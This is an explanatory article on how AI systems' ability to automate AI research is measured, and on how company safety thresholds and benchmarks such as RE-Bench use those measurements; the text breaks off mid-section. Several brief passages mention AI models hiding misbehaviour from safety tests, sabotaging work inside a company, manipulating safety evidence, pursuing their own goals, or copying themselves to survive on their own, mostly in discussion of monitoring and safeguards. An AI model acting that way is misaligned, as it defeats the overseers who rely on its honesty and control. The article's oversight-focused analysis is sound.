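# Evaluations of AI's ability to do AI research, and their use in policy thresholds and timelines forecasts

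## What are AI research evaluations for?

AI research evaluations measure how well AI systems do AI research, or how much they speed it up. AI research here means the research and engineering that companies do to make new AI models, which the industry calls AI R&D. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. The ambition has since grown to full automation of AI research, which leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have put at 2028, according to IFP, an American think tank that works on innovation policy. Companies, governments and forecasters therefore want to know how much of the work AI can already do, and whether AI progress is any faster as a result.

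### The steps of AI research

In a hypothetical project, a team suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if it saw the easy problems first. The team first chooses this idea over fifty others. Next it designs an experiment that trains two small models on the same problems, one in order of difficulty and one in random order, and compares them. Someone writes the code that sorts the problems, trains the models and tests them. The training then runs for hours or weeks while someone watches for crashes and odd behaviour. Finally, the team analyses the results and decides whether the difference is real and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger.

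*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way. OpenAI's description includes less glamorous jobs, such as building the infrastructure for large tests, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and fitting a successful idea into the main training run. A failure in any of these jobs can delay the rest of the work.

When people do AI research, choosing a direction and designing an experiment take mostly labour. Training models and testing them take large amounts of computing power ("compute"). Analysis takes some of both, because a surprising result often means another run. Automation replaces some of the labour with compute, since AI systems that write code or propose ideas run on chips. A company's compute therefore limits how many of these systems it can run, and the chips they use are unavailable for experiments.

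AI is also much better at some steps of AI research than at others, so a single figure for how much of the research it can do hides large differences. IFP separates software engineering from "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying, and considers the evidence of fast improvement clearer for engineering. Performance also varies widely within engineering. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* put the success rate of its agents (AI systems that carry out many-step work on their own) at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that serves finished models to users.

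### The feedback loop

AI research produces models that can help with further AI research. A better model can write better code and run more experiments, which can lead to a still better model that repeats the process. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described this idea in the 1960s. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his argument that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

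Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the current name for the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn speed up the next round. People use the term loosely, and much of the public argument about whether RSI "has started" comes down to which of two definitions is used. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defines it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" in a September essay quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), dated 30 November 2026, describes a narrower usage, in which the process is fully automated and needs no human intervention. RSI is under way by Amodei's definition, but nobody has shown it in the narrower sense. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October,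 Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) knew of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Some of the disagreement is factual, though. A feedback loop can exist and still be weak. If a 10% improvement in models speeds research up enough to bring a further 5%, then 2.5%, with each gain half the last, the gains shrink towards zero and total 20%. If each 10% gain brought another 10%, the gains would continue indefinitely, and if it brought more than 10%, they would keep getting larger. In his sceptical September 2026 essay *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimates that the present loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

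Two limits on how much AI can speed up research matter most for interpreting the measurements. The first is the work that AI does not speed up. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, 60 of them spent on coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, those 60 days become 6, and the cycle takes 46 days. That is a speed-up of about 2.2, and even instant coding would raise it only to 2.5. The second limit is compute, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a constraint that may tighten as the others ease. IFP even allows that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate.

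The argument on the other side is that AI could supply far more workers. Tom Davidson, of the research non-profit Forethought, suggested in Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* that the people behind the biggest innovations might number only in the double digits, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI system of the same quality. The same article cites estimates, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could become two to twenty times faster, a wide range that reflects how little anyone could determine by argument alone.

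### Why speed could leave less time for safeguards

AISI warns that faster AI progress could outpace the work of measuring capabilities, assessing risks and testing mitigations. It names offensive hacking and biological misuse as the capabilities that would arrive early. For example, suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every twelve months, and needs eight months to test each one and build the protections it requires. If AI doubles the pace of research, the next model arrives after six months, two months before the protections for the last one are ready.

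The balance of benefits and risks changes if AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else, and there are arguments for and against expecting this. Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect safety to lag. Safety is harder to measure than capability, particularly if models hide misbehaviour, and work that is hard to measure is hard to automate. Outside the companies, legislation and retraining workers take years however fast the models improve. People who no longer do the research by hand may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it. On the other hand, AI agents leave extensive logs of what they do, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI can also help build the monitoring tools.

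Some researchers hope that AI will make a breakthrough in alignment, the problem of making models follow human intentions and values. Fortune (2026) reported in September that many safety experts doubt alignment would keep up, and that OpenAI acknowledged it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### A line crossed, or a quantity growing

Policymakers and forecasters are the main users of AI research evaluations. Developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks that describe what they test for and how they will respond to the results. A framework or a law may set thresholds, which are levels of capability or acceleration that call for stronger safeguards or another stated action. Whoever applies a threshold has to decide whether a model has crossed it, and how sure they are. Forecasters, by contrast, want to know how fast a quantity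 is growing and when it will reach a given value.

A hypothetical test illustrates the difference. It measures the length of research task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The testers acknowledge that their estimates of human time may be too high or too low by a factor of two. A policy framework sets its threshold at 8 hours on this measure.

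Suppose the first model to take the test scores 40 hours, and the true value is between 20 and 80. The whole range is above the 8-hour threshold, so the model has crossed it. But a forecaster learns almost nothing, because one model's score doesn't show how fast scores are rising. It is consistent with a doubling every two months or every two years.

Now suppose instead that four models, released four months apart, score 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The doubling time is four months. If the testers overstated all the human times by a factor of two, the true values are half as large, but the doubling time is still four months. The forecaster can still extrapolate that going from 8 hours to 128 will take four doublings, or 16 months. A factor-of-two error in the starting point, in either direction, moves that date by only one doubling, to 12 or 20 months. But the official who has to apply the threshold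 can't tell whether the latest model has crossed it, because the model's true value could be anywhere from 4 to 16 hours and the threshold is in the middle of that range.

An error that all the models share may matter little to a forecast but a great deal to a threshold decision. The reverse holds for errors that change from one model to the next. If testers work harder to draw out the best performance of each newer model (elicitation), the latest score may be the most accurate in the series, while the growth rate partly reflects the testers' extra effort. An error in the growth rate also compounds. If the doubling time had been seven months, the same four doublings would have taken 28 months.

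Threshold decisions already involve this sort of uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR, an independent evaluator, reached no firmer conclusion even though it had seen a private version of the report and other internal data. The two users' needs also overlap, because some thresholds refer to the pace of progress, and an official applying one of those needs a growth rate as well.

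### Four kinds of evidence

People study the automation of AI research using four kinds of evidence, because no instrument measures it directly. Each kind leaves a different gap that they have to fill by inference.

| Evidence | Typical form | Observed directly | Left to inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on set tasks | An agent gets a research problem, tools, a budget and a scoring rule | Whether the model solved these tasks under these conditions | Whether it would do as well on real projects, with vaguer aims and no scoring rule |
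| Uplift to people | Researchers work with and without AI, or estimate their own gain in a survey | The difference in speed or quality on those tasks; in a survey, only what people believe | Whether faster individual work makes the whole research programme faster |
| Records of real work | Counts of code merged, tasks handed to agents, human interventions | How much work AI did, and how often staff accepted it | How much the work mattered, and what people would have done without AI |
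| The rate of progress itself | Scores of successive models over months or years | Whether the scores are rising faster than before | Whether AI caused the change, or more compute, money or staff did |

Set tasks give the earliest warning, because testers can try a model on them before anyone relies on it, but they are also the least like real work. Chan and colleagues note that most existing tests cover software engineering and leave out the choice of ideas. The best models can also soon score so high that a test no longer separates them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour well-defined work that can be marked automatically, and that records from inside OpenAI and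 Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in practice than in tests. Comparing test results with practice is the right kind of check, though his comparison relies on the companies' internal data.

Evidence about people is closer to the actual work of research, but its quality depends heavily on how researchers gather it. Controlled trials are expensive and need skilled participants, while surveys are cheap but may provide little useful evidence. METR (2026) objected to the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic partly relied on in a risk report, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

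Company records cover real work instead of artificial tasks, but they measure activity rather than productivity. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

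The rate of AI progress is the closest measure of what everyone wants to know, but it is the last measure available because the new models must exist first. It can also depend on whose scores one uses. IFP noted that, as of August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarking placed its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up.

### Who makes the measurements

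Developers hold most of the evidence because they have the unreleased models, the logs and the staff, and they decide what to publish. Chan and colleagues expect developers to share strong benchmark results freely, for marketing and recruitment, and perhaps to omit weak ones.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own. According to a Business Standard profile, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022 out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation work. It runs on donations and, NDTV reports, takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Salvaggio regards it as close to the industry it monitors.

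Evaluators who get access to a developer's internal data may not be able to publish all their evidence. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks for its November 2026 assessment, which put the company's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice that of a year earlier. METR discloses in the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

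Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI models and runs its own benchmarks. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a capabilities index, the ECI, which gives each model a single number so that models from different years can be compared. Epoch works largely from outside the AI companies, and other outsiders can repeat much of its work, but no one can tell from scores alone why a company's models improved.

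Governments also have institutes, including AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. IFP wants Congress to provide CAISI with at least $84 million a year. What these outsiders can measure still depends on what the companies share. In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of their research the companies have automated, or on how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

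## What do the policy thresholds say?

The companies that hold most of the evidence about automated AI research also write the thresholds for judging it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon all list automated AI research among the severe risks in their safety frameworks, but each defines it differently. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and fall well short of another's.

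### The wording at four companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still using the doubling test in November, when it declared in an amended share prospectus that the threshold had been met.

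The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is capable of recursive self-improvement. As evidence of this, OpenAI would accept either an agent that surpasses human research scientists or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months.

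OpenAI began rewriting this framework in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company was strengthening its safeguards because of a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that a new version of the framework was in preparation. But when OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it still linked to the April 2025 framework. The rewrite may also change the self-improvement thresholds, so citations of their wording should include its date.

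The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Amazon's February 2025 framework has one threshold, for AI capable of "replacing human researchers" and fully automating the development of frontier models that pose severe risks, such as speeding up biological weapons development.

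The thresholds measure three different things: what a model can do alone, how much it helps staff, and how fast progress runs.

| What it measures | Company | What someone would have to observe | Baseline | For how long | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work a model can do alone | Anthropic | Models able to replace all research scientists and engineers | Cost of the staff, within a factor of five | Not stated | Not relevant; ability is enough |
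| | OpenAI (Critical) | An agent better than human research scientists | Human scientists | Not stated | Not relevant |
| | Google DeepMind | A model able to do all the work of any team improving AI | Roughly the team's cost | Not stated | Not relevant |
| | Amazon | AI able to replace researchers and develop dangerous frontier models | Human researchers | Not stated | Not relevant |
| Help to staff | OpenAI (High) | Help equal to a good engineer for every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated | Yes; the help must come from the model |
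| Pace of progress | Anthropic | Capabilities improving twice as fast, now or in expectation | Pace without significant AI help | Not stated for the new pace | It must be plausible |
| | OpenAI (Critical) | A model generation in a fifth of the time | 2024 | Several months | Yes |
| | Google DeepMind | Substantially faster AI progress | Historical rates | Not stated | Yes |

### What a model can do alone

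A threshold based on ability doesn't require testers to wait for months of data or show that AI caused an observed change. But no company is likely to stop using human researchers just to test whether its models can replace them, so evaluators have to infer this from other tests and from records of partly automated work.

Two readers could also agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold. For example, a system might do everything in a laboratory except choose the research direction, which one person still does. It wouldn't have fully replaced the researchers, but a company that needed one researcher instead of a thousand would be in nearly the situation the threshold is meant to identify. Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" is also ambiguous, because it could mean at least one team or every team. The second meaning is much more demanding, since AI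 does some research jobs far better than others.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds also depend on cost. If a research staff costs $200 million a year, models that did the same work for $600 million would be within Anthropic's factor of five, but they would hardly be "approximately comparable" in cost, as Google DeepMind requires. If computing became cheaper, an unchanged model could cross either threshold. Amazon also requires that the automated research produce frontier models that pose severe risks, so a reader who considered those models safe could conclude that even complete automation hadn't crossed Amazon's threshold.

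### How much a model helps staff

OpenAI's High level requires less than full automation, and a model could reach it while people still directed all the work. To apply it, someone would have to compare how much each researcher gains from the model with how much they would gain from a capable human assistant. This would be difficult even with good data, because an extra engineer might help enormously if the researcher has a long queue of programming jobs, but hardly at all if they are waiting for chips.

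The 2024 baseline gets harder to use as time passes. Researchers who joined OpenAI later have no 2024 record at the company, and those who used the older tools may have forgotten how long the work took. A controlled trial could compare work with and without the current model. But researchers who have reorganised their work around AI may now be slower without it than they were in 2024, in which case the trial would exaggerate the gain.

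Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. A company could therefore reach OpenAI's High level long before its models improved any faster.

### How fast progress runs

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of AI progress at the baseline rate happening in one year. Its example uses effective computing power, which combines growth in compute and in the efficiency of algorithms. If each grows threefold in a year, effective computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means 81-fold growth in one year. Growth of 18-fold, or twice 9, would be only about 1.3 times the baseline pace.

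The pace of progress has to be at least double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. It also has to be at least double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such contributions over at least three model generations. For example, the fastest observed rate might be 10 points a year on a capabilities index. If Anthropic expected 12 points from people alone, because of larger budgets, the threshold would be 24. If it expected only 5, because the easy ideas had run out, the threshold would still be 20, so AI could double the pace from 5 points to 10 without crossing it.

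Anthropic chose this result deliberately. It explained in July that if AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress might continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That choice is coherent, but it means a company can stay below the threshold while AI does half of the work of keeping progress going. Such a company would depend heavily on AI and might have few people left who could check the research.

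Anthropic's definition leaves several terms open. It doesn't specify which measure of aggregate capabilities to use, and two indexes can show different trends for the same models. It also gives no date at which AI contributions became "significant". Staff have used models to write code for years, so one reader might end the baseline period in 2022 and another in 2025. A later end date could include faster progress in the baseline, which would raise the threshold. The standard of proof also varies within the definition. The acceleration must have causes that "likely" relate to automation, but in the detailed test it need only be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of it. The detailed test is easier to meet and is presumably the one to apply.

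The policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed. This provision lets the company act before the faster models arrive, and Anthropic relied on it for its November declaration. The drawback is that outsiders then have to check a forecast instead of a measurement.

OpenAI's test of pace has a simpler baseline but requires a much larger speedup. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an online forum, argues that the test would trigger a response too late, after about three years' worth of progress. Seven months at five times the 2024 pace would indeed produce 35 months of progress, but three months would produce only 15. The delay therefore depends on what "several months" means, which OpenAI hasn't defined. The critique also objects that OpenAI has no standard for what counts as a generation of models. OpenAI gives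 the step from o1 to o3 as an example, but a company can release many small updates or combine them into one large one.

The critics overlook some protection that OpenAI's other sign offers, since a superhuman research agent would put a model at Critical before any change in pace. Their complaint about who decides is harder to answer. They found that the documentation for GPT-5.5 listed an outside evaluator for every tracked category except self-improvement. They propose halting development once a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. This would be easier to apply, but it would measure performance on set tasks instead of the pace of progress, and it would work only if someone could build reliable tasks of that length.

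### The safeguards attached

Anthropic distinguishes between what it plans to do itself and what it believes the whole industry should do. Its own plan for the automated research threshold includes ambitious security projects and regular tests of whether its models behave as intended. It also intends to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. At least one outside expert would review its public Risk Reports on this work.

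The plan also calls for an internal team that is better at finding ways around the company's safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system. The system tests the filters against chemical and biological misuse. It does little about sabotage by AI systems inside the company, the danger Anthropic had linked to its earlier research threshold.

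The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models, and that malicious employees, including the chief executive, couldn't either. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. AI systems might have done much of the analysis behind the safety argument by then, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally.

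OpenAI requires strong security controls for a model that is High in self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient for Critical models. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might still release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

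Astra's case gives some idea of how OpenAI handles the Critical level in practice, although it concerned cybersecurity. The company worked out stronger safeguards and then prepared the model for release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, close monitoring when staff use the model, and defences against misuse after release. The first two stages matter most for automated research, because a model can speed up work on its successors even if no outside customer ever uses it.

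Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are manageable, before large-scale internal use as well as before release. Amazon commits not to deploy a model that exceeds its threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place. If "deploy" means only release to customers, Amazon could use such a model for its own research before those safeguards are in place.

### From an entry-level researcher to a doubled pace

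Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but none for AI research. In October 2024, the company added a threshold for AI research, arguing that automated research could bring advances too quickly for anyone to evaluate them. It also downgraded the earlier threshold to a prompt for more testing, because it had concluded that the ability to copy and survive, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for stronger safeguards.

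In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective computing power. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them.

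The lower level became difficult to apply within a year. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy and removed the entry-level test. The remaining threshold required AI to either replace the company's whole research staff or accelerate progress enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

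Readers then pointed out that this phrase could refer to doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that the phrase referred to overall progress in AI capabilities. The July revision excluded the case in which AI merely offsets a slowdown. Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications and acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

Critics object that companies change the thresholds as their models approach them. The timing of Anthropic's changes gives some support to this objection. Anthropic dropped the entry-level test just after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it, and the April and July changes each removed an interpretation under which a model might have crossed the threshold sooner. Even after the July change, METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold.

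There is also an innocent explanation, which is that Anthropic may have discovered the definition's flaws only when it first had to apply it to a difficult case. Matching an entry-level researcher is a poor measure of danger if AI can do junior work without speeding up progress. Anthropic also published its reasons, and a company determined never to reach the threshold would be unlikely to make the declaration it made in November. But that declaration is weaker evidence of good faith than it would once have been, because by then crossing the threshold no longer committed Anthropic to stop.

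### The dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. A form of this rule lasted until 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough from the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were ready.

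The February 2026 rewrite replaced this rule with commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume once it no longer has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay as long as it needs to match them.

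Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic defends this gap by arguing that a careful developer who stopped alone would let the least careful set the pace of development, and could no longer do safety research on the best models. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable, but each developer can make it about the others, so companies that would all prefer to slow down could keep going because none trusts the rest. Anthropic also admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

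Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. He saw flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. In October the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including the loss of the unilateral commitment. Mowshowitz discusses the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei replied to Calvin by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a delay, but it made them case by case, and the old rule had been valuable because it bound the company in advance.

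Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses, as it made explicit in April. The rewrite also added a requirement for cases where the company justifies going ahead largely by comparing its own risks with those its competitors already impose. In those cases, the chief executive can't approve the Risk Report unless the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, explicitly agree.

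## How do benchmarks test AI research ability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Most tasks in AI research benchmarks are small engineering problems in building models, such as speeding up a slow training program or repairing a damaged model. Testers can give the same problems to many models, and to human experts for comparison.

### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR published in late 2024, contains seven tasks, called environments. In one, an agent has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip (GPU). In another, it runs experiments on how a model's performance changes with size. In others, it fine-tunes a model to answer questions or repairs a language model with deliberately corrupted embeddings, the numbers that represent each piece of text.

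METR compared the AI agents with human experts. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks, with the same GPU time and scoring rules as the agents. The agents ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Agents work mostly by trial and error. In one task, for example, the agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model on four GPUs and must make the script run faster. It reads the script, changes a setting such as the number of examples the model processes at once, runs the scorer and tries again. An attempt counts only if the finished model is almost identical to the one the original script would have produced.

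The raw results come in different units, such as seconds for one task and prediction error for another, so testers convert them to a common scale. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. Suppose a program takes 4.0 seconds at the start, the reference version takes 1.0 second, and the agent's version takes 1.6 seconds. On a linear scale, the agent scores (4.0 − 1.6) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.80. On a logarithmic scale, it scores ln(4.0 / 1.6) / ln(4.0 / 1.0) = 0.66.

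| Running time | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 seconds (start) | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 seconds | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 seconds | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 second (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.17 | 1.50 |

On the linear scale, the score rises in proportion to the seconds saved, so the first halving of the running time adds twice as much as the second, whereas on the logarithmic scale every halving adds the same amount. Neither score means that the agent is 80% or 66% as good as a human expert. The score also depends on the speed of the starting program. If that program had taken 10 seconds instead of 4, the same 1.6-second program would have scored 0.93 on the linear scale. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula in *OWE-Bench*, a newer engineering benchmark, and warn that their scores are not percentages of human capability. They also cap scores at 1,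 which hides any improvement beyond the reference.

In 2024, AI agents did better than human experts when both had little time, but worse when both had a lot. An agent can write and test code within minutes, while a person is still reading the instructions. But the agents soon ran out of useful ideas, and the experts kept improving their solutions.

That 2024 comparison is no guide to current models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists pass rates for newer models, taken from METR's published logs. Grok 4 passed 44% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 45%, Claude Opus 4.5 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 97%. These figures only record whether a model reached a pass mark, so they don't show whether experts would still overtake it with enough time.

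### RE-Bench as evidence about a threshold

Amazon has used RE-Bench to judge whether its Nova models meet its threshold of being able to replace human researchers. The company's reports describe individual attempts in words but give no overall score.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) describes three environments in detail. In the embedding repair task, Nova Premier worked out from error messages that the damaged model had 13 layers and a width of 1,600, but then submitted a model that crashed during scoring. In another environment, it had to build a language model using only a short list of permitted operations. The resulting model ran correctly, but its prediction error was about the same as the starting model's. The paper praises the agent's systematic debugging, which is fair, but the agent had achieved no improvement.

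METR checked the transcripts for six tasks and re-scored the submissions by hand. It found that every solution either didn't work or was materially worse than the reference, and concluded that Nova Premier had not crossed Amazon's threshold.

Amazon tested a later model, Nova 2.0 Lite, in the same three environments (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*). This time the agent tried to repair the embeddings by copying in weights of the wrong dimensions. It eventually found a valid way to speed up the fine-tuning script. In the task with restricted operations, it kept redesigning the model but overlooked the need to train it.

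METR again judged that the model was below the threshold, relying mainly on transcripts and benchmark scores from Amazon. Amazon also gave METR information about its elicitation, which helped rule out poor testing as the sole reason for the model's low scores. The inference is easy in these cases because a model that fails to train its own submission could not replace a research staff. It would be much harder to judge whether a model that passed all seven environments was below the threshold.

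### Replicating papers and speeding up training code

OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, tests whether an agent can replicate a published machine-learning paper by writing the code and running the experiments, with partial credit given against a detailed rubric. METR reports the same pattern as on RE-Bench in 2024, where agents outperform people on short time budgets but fall behind on longer ones. Replication requires more planning than speeding up one program, but someone else has already chosen the question and shown that the method works.

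Anthropic has a narrower test, in which a model has to make a piece of AI training code run faster. The company reported that the speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. How impressive this looks depends on the measure used. The share of running time removed rose from 67% to 98%, which sounds like a modest gain, but the number of times the running time was halved rose from 1.6 to 5.7.

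No company would leave a 52-fold improvement unmade in the code it uses to train its commercial models, so the starting program must have been far from optimal. The test therefore shows how well a model can improve code with a lot of room for improvement. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model could improve code that experts have spent years refining.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the "expenditure horizon" to measure that harder ability. It is the budget at which an agent and a human produce the same improvement on the same problem. Below that budget the agent produces more improvement for the same money, and above it the human does.

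For example, suppose each $2,500 of human labour makes a program 1% faster. An agent achieves the first 1% for $500, but its progress then slows, and it reaches 1.2% after a total of $3,000. Since $3,000 of human labour would also produce a 1.2% speedup, the expenditure horizon is $3,000. Above that budget, human labour would produce a larger speedup than the agent.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The training runs are tiny compared with commercial ones, but ideas from the contest sometimes spread to much larger models. One contributor invented the Muon optimiser, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, which the developers of Kimi K2 and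 GLM-4.5 later used.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on changes that added up to a 9.8% improvement, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions, which gave about 16 hours per 1% after a correction. At $150 an hour, the 16-hour estimate comes to about $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

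The two estimates are less independent than they seem, because METR had scaled up the language model's figures to match the contributors' own. Both also leave out a lot of background work. One contributor mentioned spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. METR didn't count those hours, which equal nearly a third of the 1,650 it estimated for the entire contest.

METR then ran six models on their own, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. They started from record 78, set in March 2026, with a training time of about 86 seconds. Each run could last five days and cost up to $10,000 in model use and GPU time. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their solutions, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5%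 faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster.

The dollar figures depend heavily on what human progress costs. METR recalculated the horizons for its two best models under other assumptions:

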